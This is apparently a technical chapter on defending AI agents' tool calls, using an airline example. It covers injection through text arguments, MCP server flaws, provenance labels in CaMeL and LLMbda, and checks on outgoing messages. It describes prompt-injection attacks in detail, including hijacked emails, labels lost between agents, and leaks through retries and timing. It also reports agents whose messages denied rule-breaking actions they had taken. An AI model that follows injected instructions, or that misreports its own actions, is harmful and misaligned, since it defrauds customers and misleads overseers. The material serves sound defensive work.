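A monitor works in either case, because it needs only the trace so far. The airline could therefore have its staff write and verify plans for common procedures, including one for the customer who wanted to cancel BK4471. That plan would check whether her fare is refundable before it cancels anything, and ask her what to do if it isn't. For requests without a plan, the agent would work one call at a time under the monitor, and a clerk would take over any ticket the agent left open.

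## Text arguments that another program interprets

A verified plan may call `search_records(query)` freely if the tool's contract describes it as a lookup. But if the airline's database runs `query` as SQL, the same call could lower a fare or delete a table. The call would still pass schema validation, because the schema only requires `query` to be a string.

Other programs interpret many ordinary text arguments. A shell interprets a command line, a file system follows a path, a network library looks up a web address, and a template engine fills in the placeholders in a message. The text may also pass through several steps before a program interprets it. If the airline's accountants export the `details` field of each refund to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program may run a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula, even though the same text did nothing in the booking system. The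 export can prevent this by marking the cell as plain text.

### Two readers of one string

Premise 2 requires that what the gate reads is what the system executes. With a text argument, the gate and the interpreter each parse the string, and they may parse it differently. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this a parser differential and lists it as one of two common patterns behind input-handling bugs. The other is insufficient recognition, where the checking code can't test what the program assumes about its input.

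A gate might let a coding agent print text but not delete files. To apply that rule, it has to split each command line into separate commands. If it parses as one command what the shell parses as two, the shell runs the second one unchecked. *ParseGap* (2026) documents such mismatches between the permission checks of coding agents and the shells that run their commands.

Whether anyone can rule out disagreements between two parsers depends on the language. For rules that split text into tokens using regular expressions, *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves that a program can decide whether two sets of rules ever divide a text differently, and can produce an example if they do. For nested languages such as JSON, a program can decide whether two grammars accept the same texts if both are deterministic, meaning that a parser reading from left to right never has to guess. No program can decide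 this for all context-free grammars. *CBCL* (2026) therefore keeps its language for messages between agents within the deterministic class. Shell commands fall outside this class because how a shell reads a line can depend on its current settings and variables.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack* argues that a system can't in practice be made secure unless its inputs are simple to parse. This is a strong claim, given how many companies run databases that accept SQL. But the airline can act on it and keep using SQL if it doesn't let the model write SQL.

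### Flaws in deployed tool servers

Schemas have not prevented these flaws. The Model Context Protocol requires every tool to have an input schema, and Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found one on all 1,856 tools in 100 popular servers. They also collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers:

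| Flaw | Reports |
|---|---|
| An argument runs as a shell command | 27 |
| A path leads outside the permitted folder | 9 |
| Someone uses a tool without authorisation | 6 |
| A malicious web page reaches a server on the user's own machine | 4 |
| The server fetches an address that the caller shouldn't reach | 3 |
| An argument runs as program code | 2 |
| An argument changes a database query | 2 |

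In 43 of the 53 cases, text from the caller reached a shell, a file system, a network library, a code interpreter or a database. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 vulnerabilities up to February 2026 and traced 18 of them to weak input checks. Both teams searched public vulnerability records for the same period, so their counts probably overlap heavily.

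Published reports of flaws don't show how common those flaws are. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a pattern-based scanner over the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. It flagged possible command injection, the first row of the table, in 152 of them (1.06%). Kraishan checked 42 of those findings by hand and only 7 were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. The true share may be higher because this estimate leaves out flaws that the scanner missed. Unchecked fetching of web addresses was about five times as common, at 0.95% after the same correction.

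Tests on running servers also find less severe flaws. *ToFu* (2026) sent test inputs to 273 servers, and most of the bugs it reported involved text that a tool repeats or logs, files that the caller names, or addresses that the caller supplies. Command injection may dominate published reports because it is so severe. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls, so an attacker wouldn't need to find a flaw in them.

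In the sample that Shi, Fu and colleagues examined, repairs changed 204 lines on average, and 4 of 41 left the server exploitable. For servers whose code a company can't change, they propose adding warnings to the tool descriptions and asking the model to reconsider each call. With GPT-4o, this cut the share of successful attacks from 56.6% to 0.04%. Much of the gain probably came from making the model more cautious in general, because before the reconsidering step, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw lowered the share to 9.9%, close to the 6.7% for the right warning. The method makes the model less likely to send a dangerous string, but the server would still run any it received.

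### Four designs for one search tool

Suppose a customer asks, "Which of my flights in May were delayed?" The airline could build `search_records` to answer her in four ways.

A raw query string lets the agent run any query the database supports. The gate can check little beyond the string's length unless it has its own SQL parser, which may interpret the string differently from the database. The airline can instead enforce limits in the database by giving the agent a read-only account that can access only a view containing this customer's rows. The database applies those permissions to the query it runs, so the gate doesn't need to interpret the string.

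A pattern filter checks the text of the string, for example accepting it only if it starts with `SELECT` and doesn't contain `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. This filter would accept a request for every customer's bookings, and in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. It would also block a harmless search for bookings with the status "update pending". A more complex pattern can't solve this, because SQL allows queries inside queries to any depth, which a standard regular expression can't describe. The lecture notes *secure input handling* argue more broadly that validation is sometimes the wrong remedy, since most such problems come from incorrect or unintended parsing.

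A prepared statement avoids the unintended parsing. The airline's programmers write the query in advance and leave slots for the values:

```sql
SELECT booking_id, flight_date, status
FROM bookings
WHERE customer_id = ?
  AND flight_date BETWEEN ? AND ?
  AND status = ?;
```

In a parameterized query, the database parses the SQL text first and receives the values separately, so a value can't add a condition or a second command. An airline's query tool can then take two dates and a status from a list as its arguments, while the airline's code takes the customer's number from the login session. An ordinary schema covers these arguments, and a programmer has to review the SQL only once.

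Some database libraries imitate prepared statements by pasting the values into the query text, so protection against injection depends on how well they quote those values. A prepared statement can also treat a value as a search pattern, as with SQL's `LIKE` operator, and then a wildcard in the value can match every row.

The agent can run only the statements that someone has already written. A slot can hold a value but not a column or an operator, so a search by fare needs another statement. If customers could filter on any of seven columns, each at most once and with any of six operators, every column would have seven options, counting "no filter". Covering every combination would take 7⁷, or 823,543, statements.

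With a structured query object, code assembles these statements when it needs them. The model fills in a form:

```json
{
  "table": "bookings",
  "columns": ["booking_id", "flight_date"],
  "conditions": [
    { "column": "flight_date", "operator": ">=", "value": "2026-05-01" },
    { "column": "flight_date", "operator": "<",  "value": "2026-06-01" },
    { "column": "status",      "operator": "=",  "value": "delayed" }
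  ]
}
```

The airline's code checks the table, columns and operators against fixed lists, writes the SQL and puts the values in placeholders. The gate reads the same object as the code that writes the SQL. The translator could still make a mistake, but it is a short program that the airline can test.

OpenAI's 2024 sample schema follows this design. The sample request is for the user's orders from May of the previous year that were fulfilled but not delivered on time. Finding late orders requires comparing two columns, which the schema allows because a condition's value can be text, a number or the name of another column.

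The sample schema can't express many other questions. It has no joins, counts or averages. The conditions form a flat list with no "or", so "delayed or cancelled" takes two calls if the code requires every condition to hold. A value can't be null, so the agent can't ask for orders whose delivery date is blank. The agent can choose ascending or descending order but not which column to sort by.

The schema also lets a condition name any column, although it limits the columns that a query returns to seven. If the code behind it accepted every name, the agent could filter on data that it isn't allowed to see. For example, an airline might store a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each customer. The agent could ask for the customer's bookings where the score is above 50, see whether any come back, then try 25 or 75, and find the exact score in seven queries. Applying the list of permitted columns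 to conditions too would prevent this. None of the seven columns identifies the customer, so the code has to restrict every query to the person who is logged in.

| Design | What the gate can check | What the agent can no longer ask |
|---|---|---|
| Raw query string | Length only, so the database has to enforce permissions | Nothing, within those permissions |
| Pattern filter | Spelling | Anything that contains a banned word |
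| Prepared statement | The type and range of every value | Anything without its own statement |
| Structured query object | Table, columns, operators and values | Joins and totals, and in OpenAI's sample "or" and blank values |

Customers ask mostly about their own bookings, so a few prepared statements would probably be enough for most of them. An agent that helps the airline's analysts needs joins and totals, and may therefore do better with raw queries on a read-only copy of the data.

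### Command lines, paths and addresses

A shell takes a command line as one string, splits it into words, replaces variables with their values, and may divide it into several commands. A program can skip the shell by starting another program with an array of arguments. With `["git", "diff", "main"]`, for example, the items reach Git exactly as written. A gate can check that array like any other.

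He, Patel and Wang recommend this after studying a flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control program. Before version 2025.12.17, the server passed the arguments of some tools to Git without cleaning them, so an attacker who could influence the arguments could run commands with the server's permissions. Passing arguments as a list stops the shell from interpreting them, but Git still does. Like most command-line programs, Git treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option, and some options write files. The tool should therefore accept only the names of existing branches.

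*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when an agent starts a tool from a command line, the shell interprets the agent's text before the tool runs, so an attack can succeed even if the tool has no flaws.

Paths need a different fix, because one file can have many paths. If the airline keeps each customer's receipts in a separate folder, it isn't enough for `get_receipt(path)` to check that the path begins with the right folder, because the rest of the path could lead out again through the parent folder or a link. The code should first resolve all such steps to get the file's canonical absolute path, then check that path and open it. Anthropic's Git server also had this problem. Its operators could confine it to one repository, but its check on paths was incomplete.

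Web addresses are harder to check, because the owner of a domain name can change which machine it points to, and a site can redirect visitors to another. Shi, Fu and colleagues describe Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to Markdown. Attackers could make it fetch pages from inside its own network. A contributor added a filter that refused private addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could get around it. A stronger check would look up the domain's IP address, test it, connect only to that address, and repeat these steps for each redirect.

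The airline can avoid paths by offering `get_receipt(receipt_id)` and looking up the file in its own table. The identifier has no parts to interpret, and the gate can check whose receipt it is. The agent can then open only files that the airline has registered. This works for receipts but not for a research agent that follows links. The model can also pick the wrong identifier, and the gate won't catch the mistake if both receipts belong to the same customer. *Look Before You Leap* discourages opaque handles for a related reason, that they contain nothing to compare with the thing they refer to. The airline could also require the flight date and refuse the call when the date doesn't match the receipt.

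### Checking commands and edits before they take effect

Coding agents often need command lines because nobody can list in advance every program they will use. A gate can at least check that a command is valid. *Look Before You Leap* tested such a check on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid examples from a human-maintained collection. The others named a program that doesn't exist, broke the shell's syntax, or used a long or short option that the program doesn't have.

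The checker runs the shell's own parser on the command, looks up whether the program exists and compares the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, partly because the checker uses the shell's parser rather than an imitation of it. All 198 false alarms involved options that exist but that the checker failed to find in the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing more errors, but none of the invalid test commands used that kind.

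Four in five test commands were invalid, probably a far higher share than in normal use. If only 1 in 100 were invalid, the full check would catch about 10 bad commands in every 1,000 and flag 99 good ones, so about nine out of ten alarms would be false. The study suggests that the syntax and program checks should block a command while the option check only warns. Only 42 of the study's commands were written by a model, and all were valid, so it can't show how often agents make these mistakes.

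The same study tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. It determined the correct result of each edit in advance, then shifted or re-indented the code, as might happen if a file changes after the agent reads it. After a shift of one line, edits that located code by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without causing an error. Edits that located code by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

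Edits that quoted the code to be replaced never changed the wrong place when the match had to be exact and unique. However, only 17.6% succeeded in the altered files, and the rest failed with an error. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% silently changed the wrong place. When one edit covered several places, this happened in 39% of cases.

The quoted code is a safer argument than the line numbers, even though it is an unrestricted string and they are integers that satisfy any schema. It is safer because the editing program compares it with the file and doesn't run it.

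Neither check tests whether an action is a good idea. A command that deletes the wrong folder can have correct syntax, name an installed program and use documented options, and an edit can replace the intended lines with faulty code. *Look Before You Leap* assumes an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to get past the check, and an attacker would write valid commands. To block a harmful valid command, a gate needs a rule about effects, such as the refund limit, but a command line rarely states its effects in a form the gate can compare with a limit. An airline whose agent maintains its website could instead run the commands in an isolated copy of the code, where a wrong deletion affects only the copy, and review the changes before they go live.

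## Tracking where an argument's value came from

A call can have valid syntax, satisfy every precondition and still do harm because one of its values came from the wrong person. Suppose the airline adds an `account` argument to `issue_refund` so that it can pay refunds by bank transfer. The customer with booking BK4471 asks the agent to send her $300 refund to the account number in her travel agent's last email. The agent instead copies the number from an email just sent by a stranger posing as the travel agent. The number has the right form, the booking is hers and the refund doesn't exceed the price, so the gate approves the call and the stranger gets the money.

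The gate could have stopped this if it had had access to the number's provenance, the record of which sources a value comes from. The number alone isn't enough, since a stranger's account number looks just like a travel agent's. Software therefore has to label each value when it enters the system and keep track of the label as the agent uses the value.

### How labels spread

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that labels usually cover integrity and confidentiality. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. A value computed from others gets the join of their labels, the least restrictive label that respects all of them. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. If the customer and her travel agent may read her flight time, and the customer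 and a clerk may read her medical note, only the customer may read a message that contains both.

Kolluri and colleagues consider two rules sufficient for most tool calls. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a refund, only if trusted information led to the call and supplied the arguments that matter. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

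Copying the account number from the email is a direct flow. An email can also affect a call without supplying any of its values:

```python
if "urgent" in email.text:
    amount_cents = 30000
else:
    amount_cents = 15000
```

Neither amount comes from the email, but the email's author decides which one the airline pays. This is an indirect flow. To track it, an interpreter also keeps a label for its current position in the program. Inside a branch, that label includes the condition's label, and the interpreter adds the combined label to every value assigned there.

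Labels spread quickly through a language model because any part of its input can affect any word of its output. The output therefore has to carry the labels of everything the model has read. In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email in the record makes every later call untrusted, so the first rule blocks every refund after that.

### CaMeL, step by step

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed defending against prompt injection by splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, such as `$email-summary-1`, so an injected instruction never reaches it. But *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an email can still make the quarantined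 model return an attacker's address, which the agent then uses in a call the user did ask for.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap with labels:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each tool's output with its sources and permitted readers.
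3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a declared type. The value inherits the text's labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that sees the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives a short example. The user wants the agent to look up Bob's address in the latest email she received and remind him that they are meeting the next day. The privileged model's program works like this:

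```python
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    question="Which address does Bob use?",
    source=message,
    answer_type=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address,
           subject="Reminder",
           body="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | The mailbox | Untrusted |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `message` | Untrusted |
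| `subject` and `body` | The program, written from the user's request | Trusted |

Suppose an attacker wrote the last email and gave his own address as Bob's. The type `EmailStr` accepts any well-formed address, so the quarantined model returns the attacker's. The program doesn't change, because the model that wrote it never saw the email. The policy on the last call requires a trusted recipient, and this one is untrusted. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, the system can ask her to approve it. She would get the same request if the email really came from Bob, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

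Such a program can also be checked before it runs, as CaMeLoT does by tracing the label of `address` to the `recipient` argument.

### Tasks finished and attacks stopped

The June 2025 revision of the CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67%, which Tallam and Miller (2025) use in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. Two injected attacks succeeded in the paper's tests. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

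Later reruns show how much CaMeL's policies reduce task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks, the same 37.5% rate as the other two models. The matching rates suggest that the policies rule out particular tasks, whichever model writes the program. In the Haiku run, CaMeL also completed only 6 of 21 Slack tasks but 28 of 40 office tasks, so the average over all suites is a poor guide to any one kind of work.

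Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that the fixed plan stops from those that need a policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that a program for the user's task wouldn't contain. For example, an instruction to send money can't succeed if the program only summarises transactions. In the other 47, the program already makes the kind of call the attacker wants. Even in those cases, CaMeL without policies resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo. On this benchmark, the policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a few more attacks. But an attacker who knew the design would aim at those 47 cases, so the benchmark probably understates how much the policies help.

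The fixed plan can also fail to limit which tools an attacker can call. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which let the file's author call any of them. Without policies, two attacks succeeded this way.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the fixed plan alone, with no policies set. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program's steps were fixed before any data came in. For example, if a tool returned figures for the wrong dates, the program might use them anyway.

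The privileged model also has to write code that reads a tool's result before seeing an example of one. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the result format to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The optional result schemas in the Model Context Protocol could supply that format.

CaMeL also takes longer, because a program that reads ten emails may need ten calls to the quarantined model. ToolFence's developers tested their defence against CaMeL in September 2026, and *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions to the prompt.

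### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested what happens when one CaMeL agent calls another. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the resulting summary into an instruction to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the hidden text and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. Each agent had followed CaMeL's design, but the summary lost the label recording its source when it passed between agents.

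Their remedy splits each request to another agent into two arguments. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter rejects it if any part depends on a tool's output. The other holds labelled values, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the split. The split lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average across the industrial tasks.

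These attack rates come from a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because participants in a large red-teaming competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Interpreters can also lose labels inside a single program. Garby and colleagues revive an example from the 1970s. In an airline version, `ill` is confidential, and the stranger shouldn't learn its value:

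```python
unset = True
leak = True
if ill:
    unset = False
if unset:
    leak = False
if leak:
    send_message(stranger, "hello")
```

If the customer is ill, the program sets `unset` to false and labels it confidential. It then skips the second branch, so `leak` stays true with a public label, and the message goes out. If she is well, the program skips the first branch and sets `leak` to false, and no message goes out. The stranger can tell whether she is ill by whether he gets a message. CaMeL's interpreter does not detect this because it labels only the assignments that run.

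Their alternative is LLMbda, a small formal programming language with operations for prompting a model, copying a conversation and clearing it. Every value v carries a label l, written l:v. When a program sends a value to the model, the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the value's, and the model's reply takes this new label. If a program in a confidential branch tries to write to a public conversation, the run stops. If the same rule applied to variables, it would stop the program above at `unset = False`, so the stranger would get no message in either case.

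The main theorem concerns an observer who may see only values up to some label m. Take two starting points that differ only in what this observer can't see, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q from each. The theorem states that some ω exists with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω, and hidden data has no effect on what the observer sees. If some runs get stuck, hidden data can influence which ones, but the effect is limited. Half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all outcomes is at most the average chance of getting stuck. For example, if runs get stuck 2% of the time with one email and 4% with another, the average is 3%, so the differences add up to at most 6 percentage points.

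For the refund, the observer is someone who sees only trusted values. Changing the text of an untrusted email can't change the trusted account numbers that the agent produces, except by stopping the run. If the payment tool accepts only trusted numbers, the stranger can't choose the account. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, and the proofs cover every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. The airline still has to label its sources correctly and make the payment tool reject untrusted numbers.

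LLMbda also has an `endorse` operation, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't expose confidential data, but does let an attacker influence whatever the program endorsed. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent, Randori, whose model can add endorsements to its program before seeing any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The comparison is tilted towards Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its model waive a label. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved the document with changed payment instructions, which also got past CaMeL. Without endorsement, one of the two models tested completed 5 fewer runs and the other 6 fewer, and no attack succeeded.

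### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies. An airline can handle this work more easily than a private user, since its staff can write one policy for `issue_refund` that applies to every customer.

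Tallam and Miller propose ways to make this manageable for large companies. Staff would write policies in a declarative language such as Rego and reuse common rules across tools. Policies would also depend on risk. Reading a booking would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if an argument is untrusted, and irreversible actions such as payments would keep the full checks and also need multi-factor approval. They also suggest storing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsers where the data has a fixed format. They estimate that this could halve token use and delays, but they haven't published the tests behind the estimate or reported trying the risk levels on an agent.

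Even good policies produce confirmation requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted them on AgentDojo, over the tasks that each agent completed with o3-mini:

| Agent | Confirmations | Tasks completed with no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
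| Prudentia, which also shows the model the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels therefore lead to fewer approval requests than the common practice of asking every time. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, the user would answer one question instead of ten. But she would have to read the email carefully, because a hidden eleventh item would have the same authority as her own request.

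The researchers assumed that users approve every necessary action and stop every malicious one, so these counts don't show how people behave after thirty requests. Willison points out that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A confirmation helps most if it shows where the value came from, as in "this account number is from an email that arrived today from an address you have never written to".

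### When the plan depends on the email

CaMeL struggles with a request such as "do what my travel agent's email says". FIDES can handle it by letting its planning model open the email, but every action with consequences then needs approval. The user can also endorse the whole email, which carries the risk just described.

A narrower solution is to restrict the quarantined model's output to a short list, such as `cancel`, `refund` and `change_name`, and give the program a branch for each. An attacker who controls the email can pick one of these three actions, which gives him at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence. He can't add a fourth action or supply an account number. This works when the airline can list the likely requests in advance, but each branch still has to be safe for the customer if an attacker picks it.

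### Leaks through timing, errors and retries

Labels on values don't cover everything an outsider can observe. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so the page's owner can read the secret from the access log. An error that occurs only for some secret values reveals one bit, and the time a program takes can reveal more. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops, returning errors as ordinary results and padding sensitive operations to a fixed duration. Fixed durations would be hard for an agent to achieve, since a model's response time varies and other companies' servers add their own delays.

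CaMeL's retries make the error channel worse. When a policy blocks a program, ordinary code outside the interpreter can start another attempt, and that code doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 attempts would be enough to reveal it. Randori avoids this by retrying in a practice version of the bank with no real data. It runs the finished program once on the real accounts and doesn't retry if that run fails.

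## Messages to people as an action

Preconditions, plan checks and labels all rely on the airline knowing what a call does. It knows what `issue_refund` does because its own payment system pays the money, and it can work out what a database will do with a string. But the effect of `send_message(customer_id, body)` depends on what the customer believes after reading the message and what she does next, neither of which appears in the call.

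The message "Your refund is on its way" is a useful update if the airline has sent the refund and false if it has refused it, and a gate that can read the booking can distinguish the two cases. "You may want to book another flight soon" is harder to check because it is good advice for some customers but leads others to pay for a seat they don't need, depending on travel plans the airline doesn't know.

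### What a gate can check in a message

| Part of the message | A rule the gate can enforce |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The message goes only to the logged-in customer |
| Rate | One customer gets at most five messages an hour |
| Length | The body has at most 100 words |
| Links | Every address is on a list of the airline's own pages |
| Attachments | Every file is a receipt for one of this customer's bookings |
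| Provenance | Nothing in the body comes from data that the recipient may not read |
| Agreement with a record | A refund that the body mentions equals the refund in the booking |

The gate can check most of these rules without interpreting the body. The link rule has to account for bare domain names, because many phones turn them into links. The last rule is much harder to check than the others, because software first has to find the claim in the prose.

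Rules of this kind can't check every statement for truth. If the agent writes that a storm will clear by evening, the airline has no record to compare that with. Promises are hard to detect, since "we'll make sure you're looked after" may sound like an offer to pay for a hotel but contains no amount. A gate that checks for false sentences will also miss pressure made up of true statements, such as an hourly reminder that seats are selling, and replies that mislead by leaving something out.

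Promises can cost the airline money directly. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer and bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

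A gate on the refund tool would not have helped Air Canada, because the airline would have had to pay for its chatbot's false answer even if the gate had correctly blocked every late bereavement refund. Limiting the refunds an agent can issue therefore does not stop it from promising them in a message.

A German court reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two managing directors of a beauty-treatment company responsible for their chatbot's statements, regardless of the data it had learned from. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot had falsely called the directors specialists in aesthetic medicine.

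### One reply in four designs

Suppose the customer cancels booking BK4471 within 24 hours. Under the airline's rules, she can get $300 back on her card or a $300 voucher. She writes, "I've cancelled. What happens to my money?"

With free text, the agent might explain both options and ask which she prefers. It might also write, "Your $300 voucher is ready. Reply YES today to claim it." She can have a voucher, so the second reply contains no false amount or status, but she may give up her cash without learning it was an option. Both replies pass the rules on recipient, rate and length. Free text does let the agent answer anything she asks.

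With a template, the airline's staff write the message in advance and leave typed slots:

```
We have cancelled booking {booking_id}. You can have {amount}
back on your card or as a voucher. Reply CARD or VOUCHER.
```

To send a refund message, the agent chooses a template and a booking, and ordinary code fills in the amount from the booking record. The template can have a precondition like any other tool, in this case that the customer has cancelled and the airline owes her the full price. Staff can read 40 templates in an afternoon. They need to check the preconditions as carefully as the wording, because the airline may also have a voucher-only template for cheaper fares, which the agent could send her by mistake. The slots must also be narrow, since a slot called `note` that accepts any string lets the agent write free text again. If she asks something nobody expected, such as whether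 cancelling affects her daughter's seat on another booking, the agent has no template to answer with.

The third design keeps free text and compares the facts in it with the booking. This would stop a reply that claims a $200 refund when the record shows $300, but not the voucher reply. The agent could also list its facts in typed fields beside the body, such as `stated_refund_cents`, and the gate could check those exactly, but the body could still differ from the fields. So a program still has to read the prose, and when it misreads a correct reply, the customer waits longer or gets a worse answer.

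Agents contradict their own records often enough to make this check worthwhile. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules in 3,120 simulated episodes and had two judge models compare each agent's messages with its actions. The agent broke a rule in 287 episodes, and in 26.1% of those, both judges agreed that its message denied the action it had taken. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal after the deadline, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't process the withdrawal. A person reviewing only the conversation would think the agent had followed the rules.

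In the fourth design, a clerk reads each draft before it goes out. The agent can write about anything, but the customer no longer gets an immediate reply. Hospitals have tried this with drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In working pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings in the pilots were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

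Human review does catch errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after a person checked notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The error in the voucher reply is an omission, so the clerk's screen should show, beside the draft, what the airline owes the customer.

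| Design | What happens to the voucher-only reply | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | It goes out | Nothing |
| Template with typed slots | The gate blocks it, if the preconditions are right | Answers that no template covers |
| Free text with a fact check | It goes out, because the stated facts are true | Correct replies that the check rejects |
| Human approval | It goes out if the clerk misses the omission | An immediate answer |

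### Translating a reply into logic

Amazon sells a more ambitious version of the fact check, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a reply with the company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy document into a set of logical rules, M. People can inspect, test and correct them.
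2. Three models each translate the reply into premises P and a conclusion C. "Since you cancelled within 24 hours, you can have your money back" has the cancellation time as its premise and the refund as its conclusion.
3. An SMT solver compares the three translations. By default, all three have to agree on a claim, or the result is "ambiguous".
4. The solver checks the claim against M. It is valid if M and P together imply C, and invalid if they imply that C is false. If they imply neither, the result is "satisfiable", meaning that the claim could be true or false depending on facts that the reply leaves out.

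Before step 4, the solver also tests whether P contradicts M. This test has to come first because anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver would otherwise find any conclusion valid.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, with rules that nobody had corrected by hand. They report 99.4% soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. Of the system's 1,689 decisions, 179 were approvals, and 10 of those were wrong, or about one in 18. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

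AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On this benchmark the system detected 14.9% of correct responses, so the advertised figure seems closer to soundness than to the share of correct responses the system passes.

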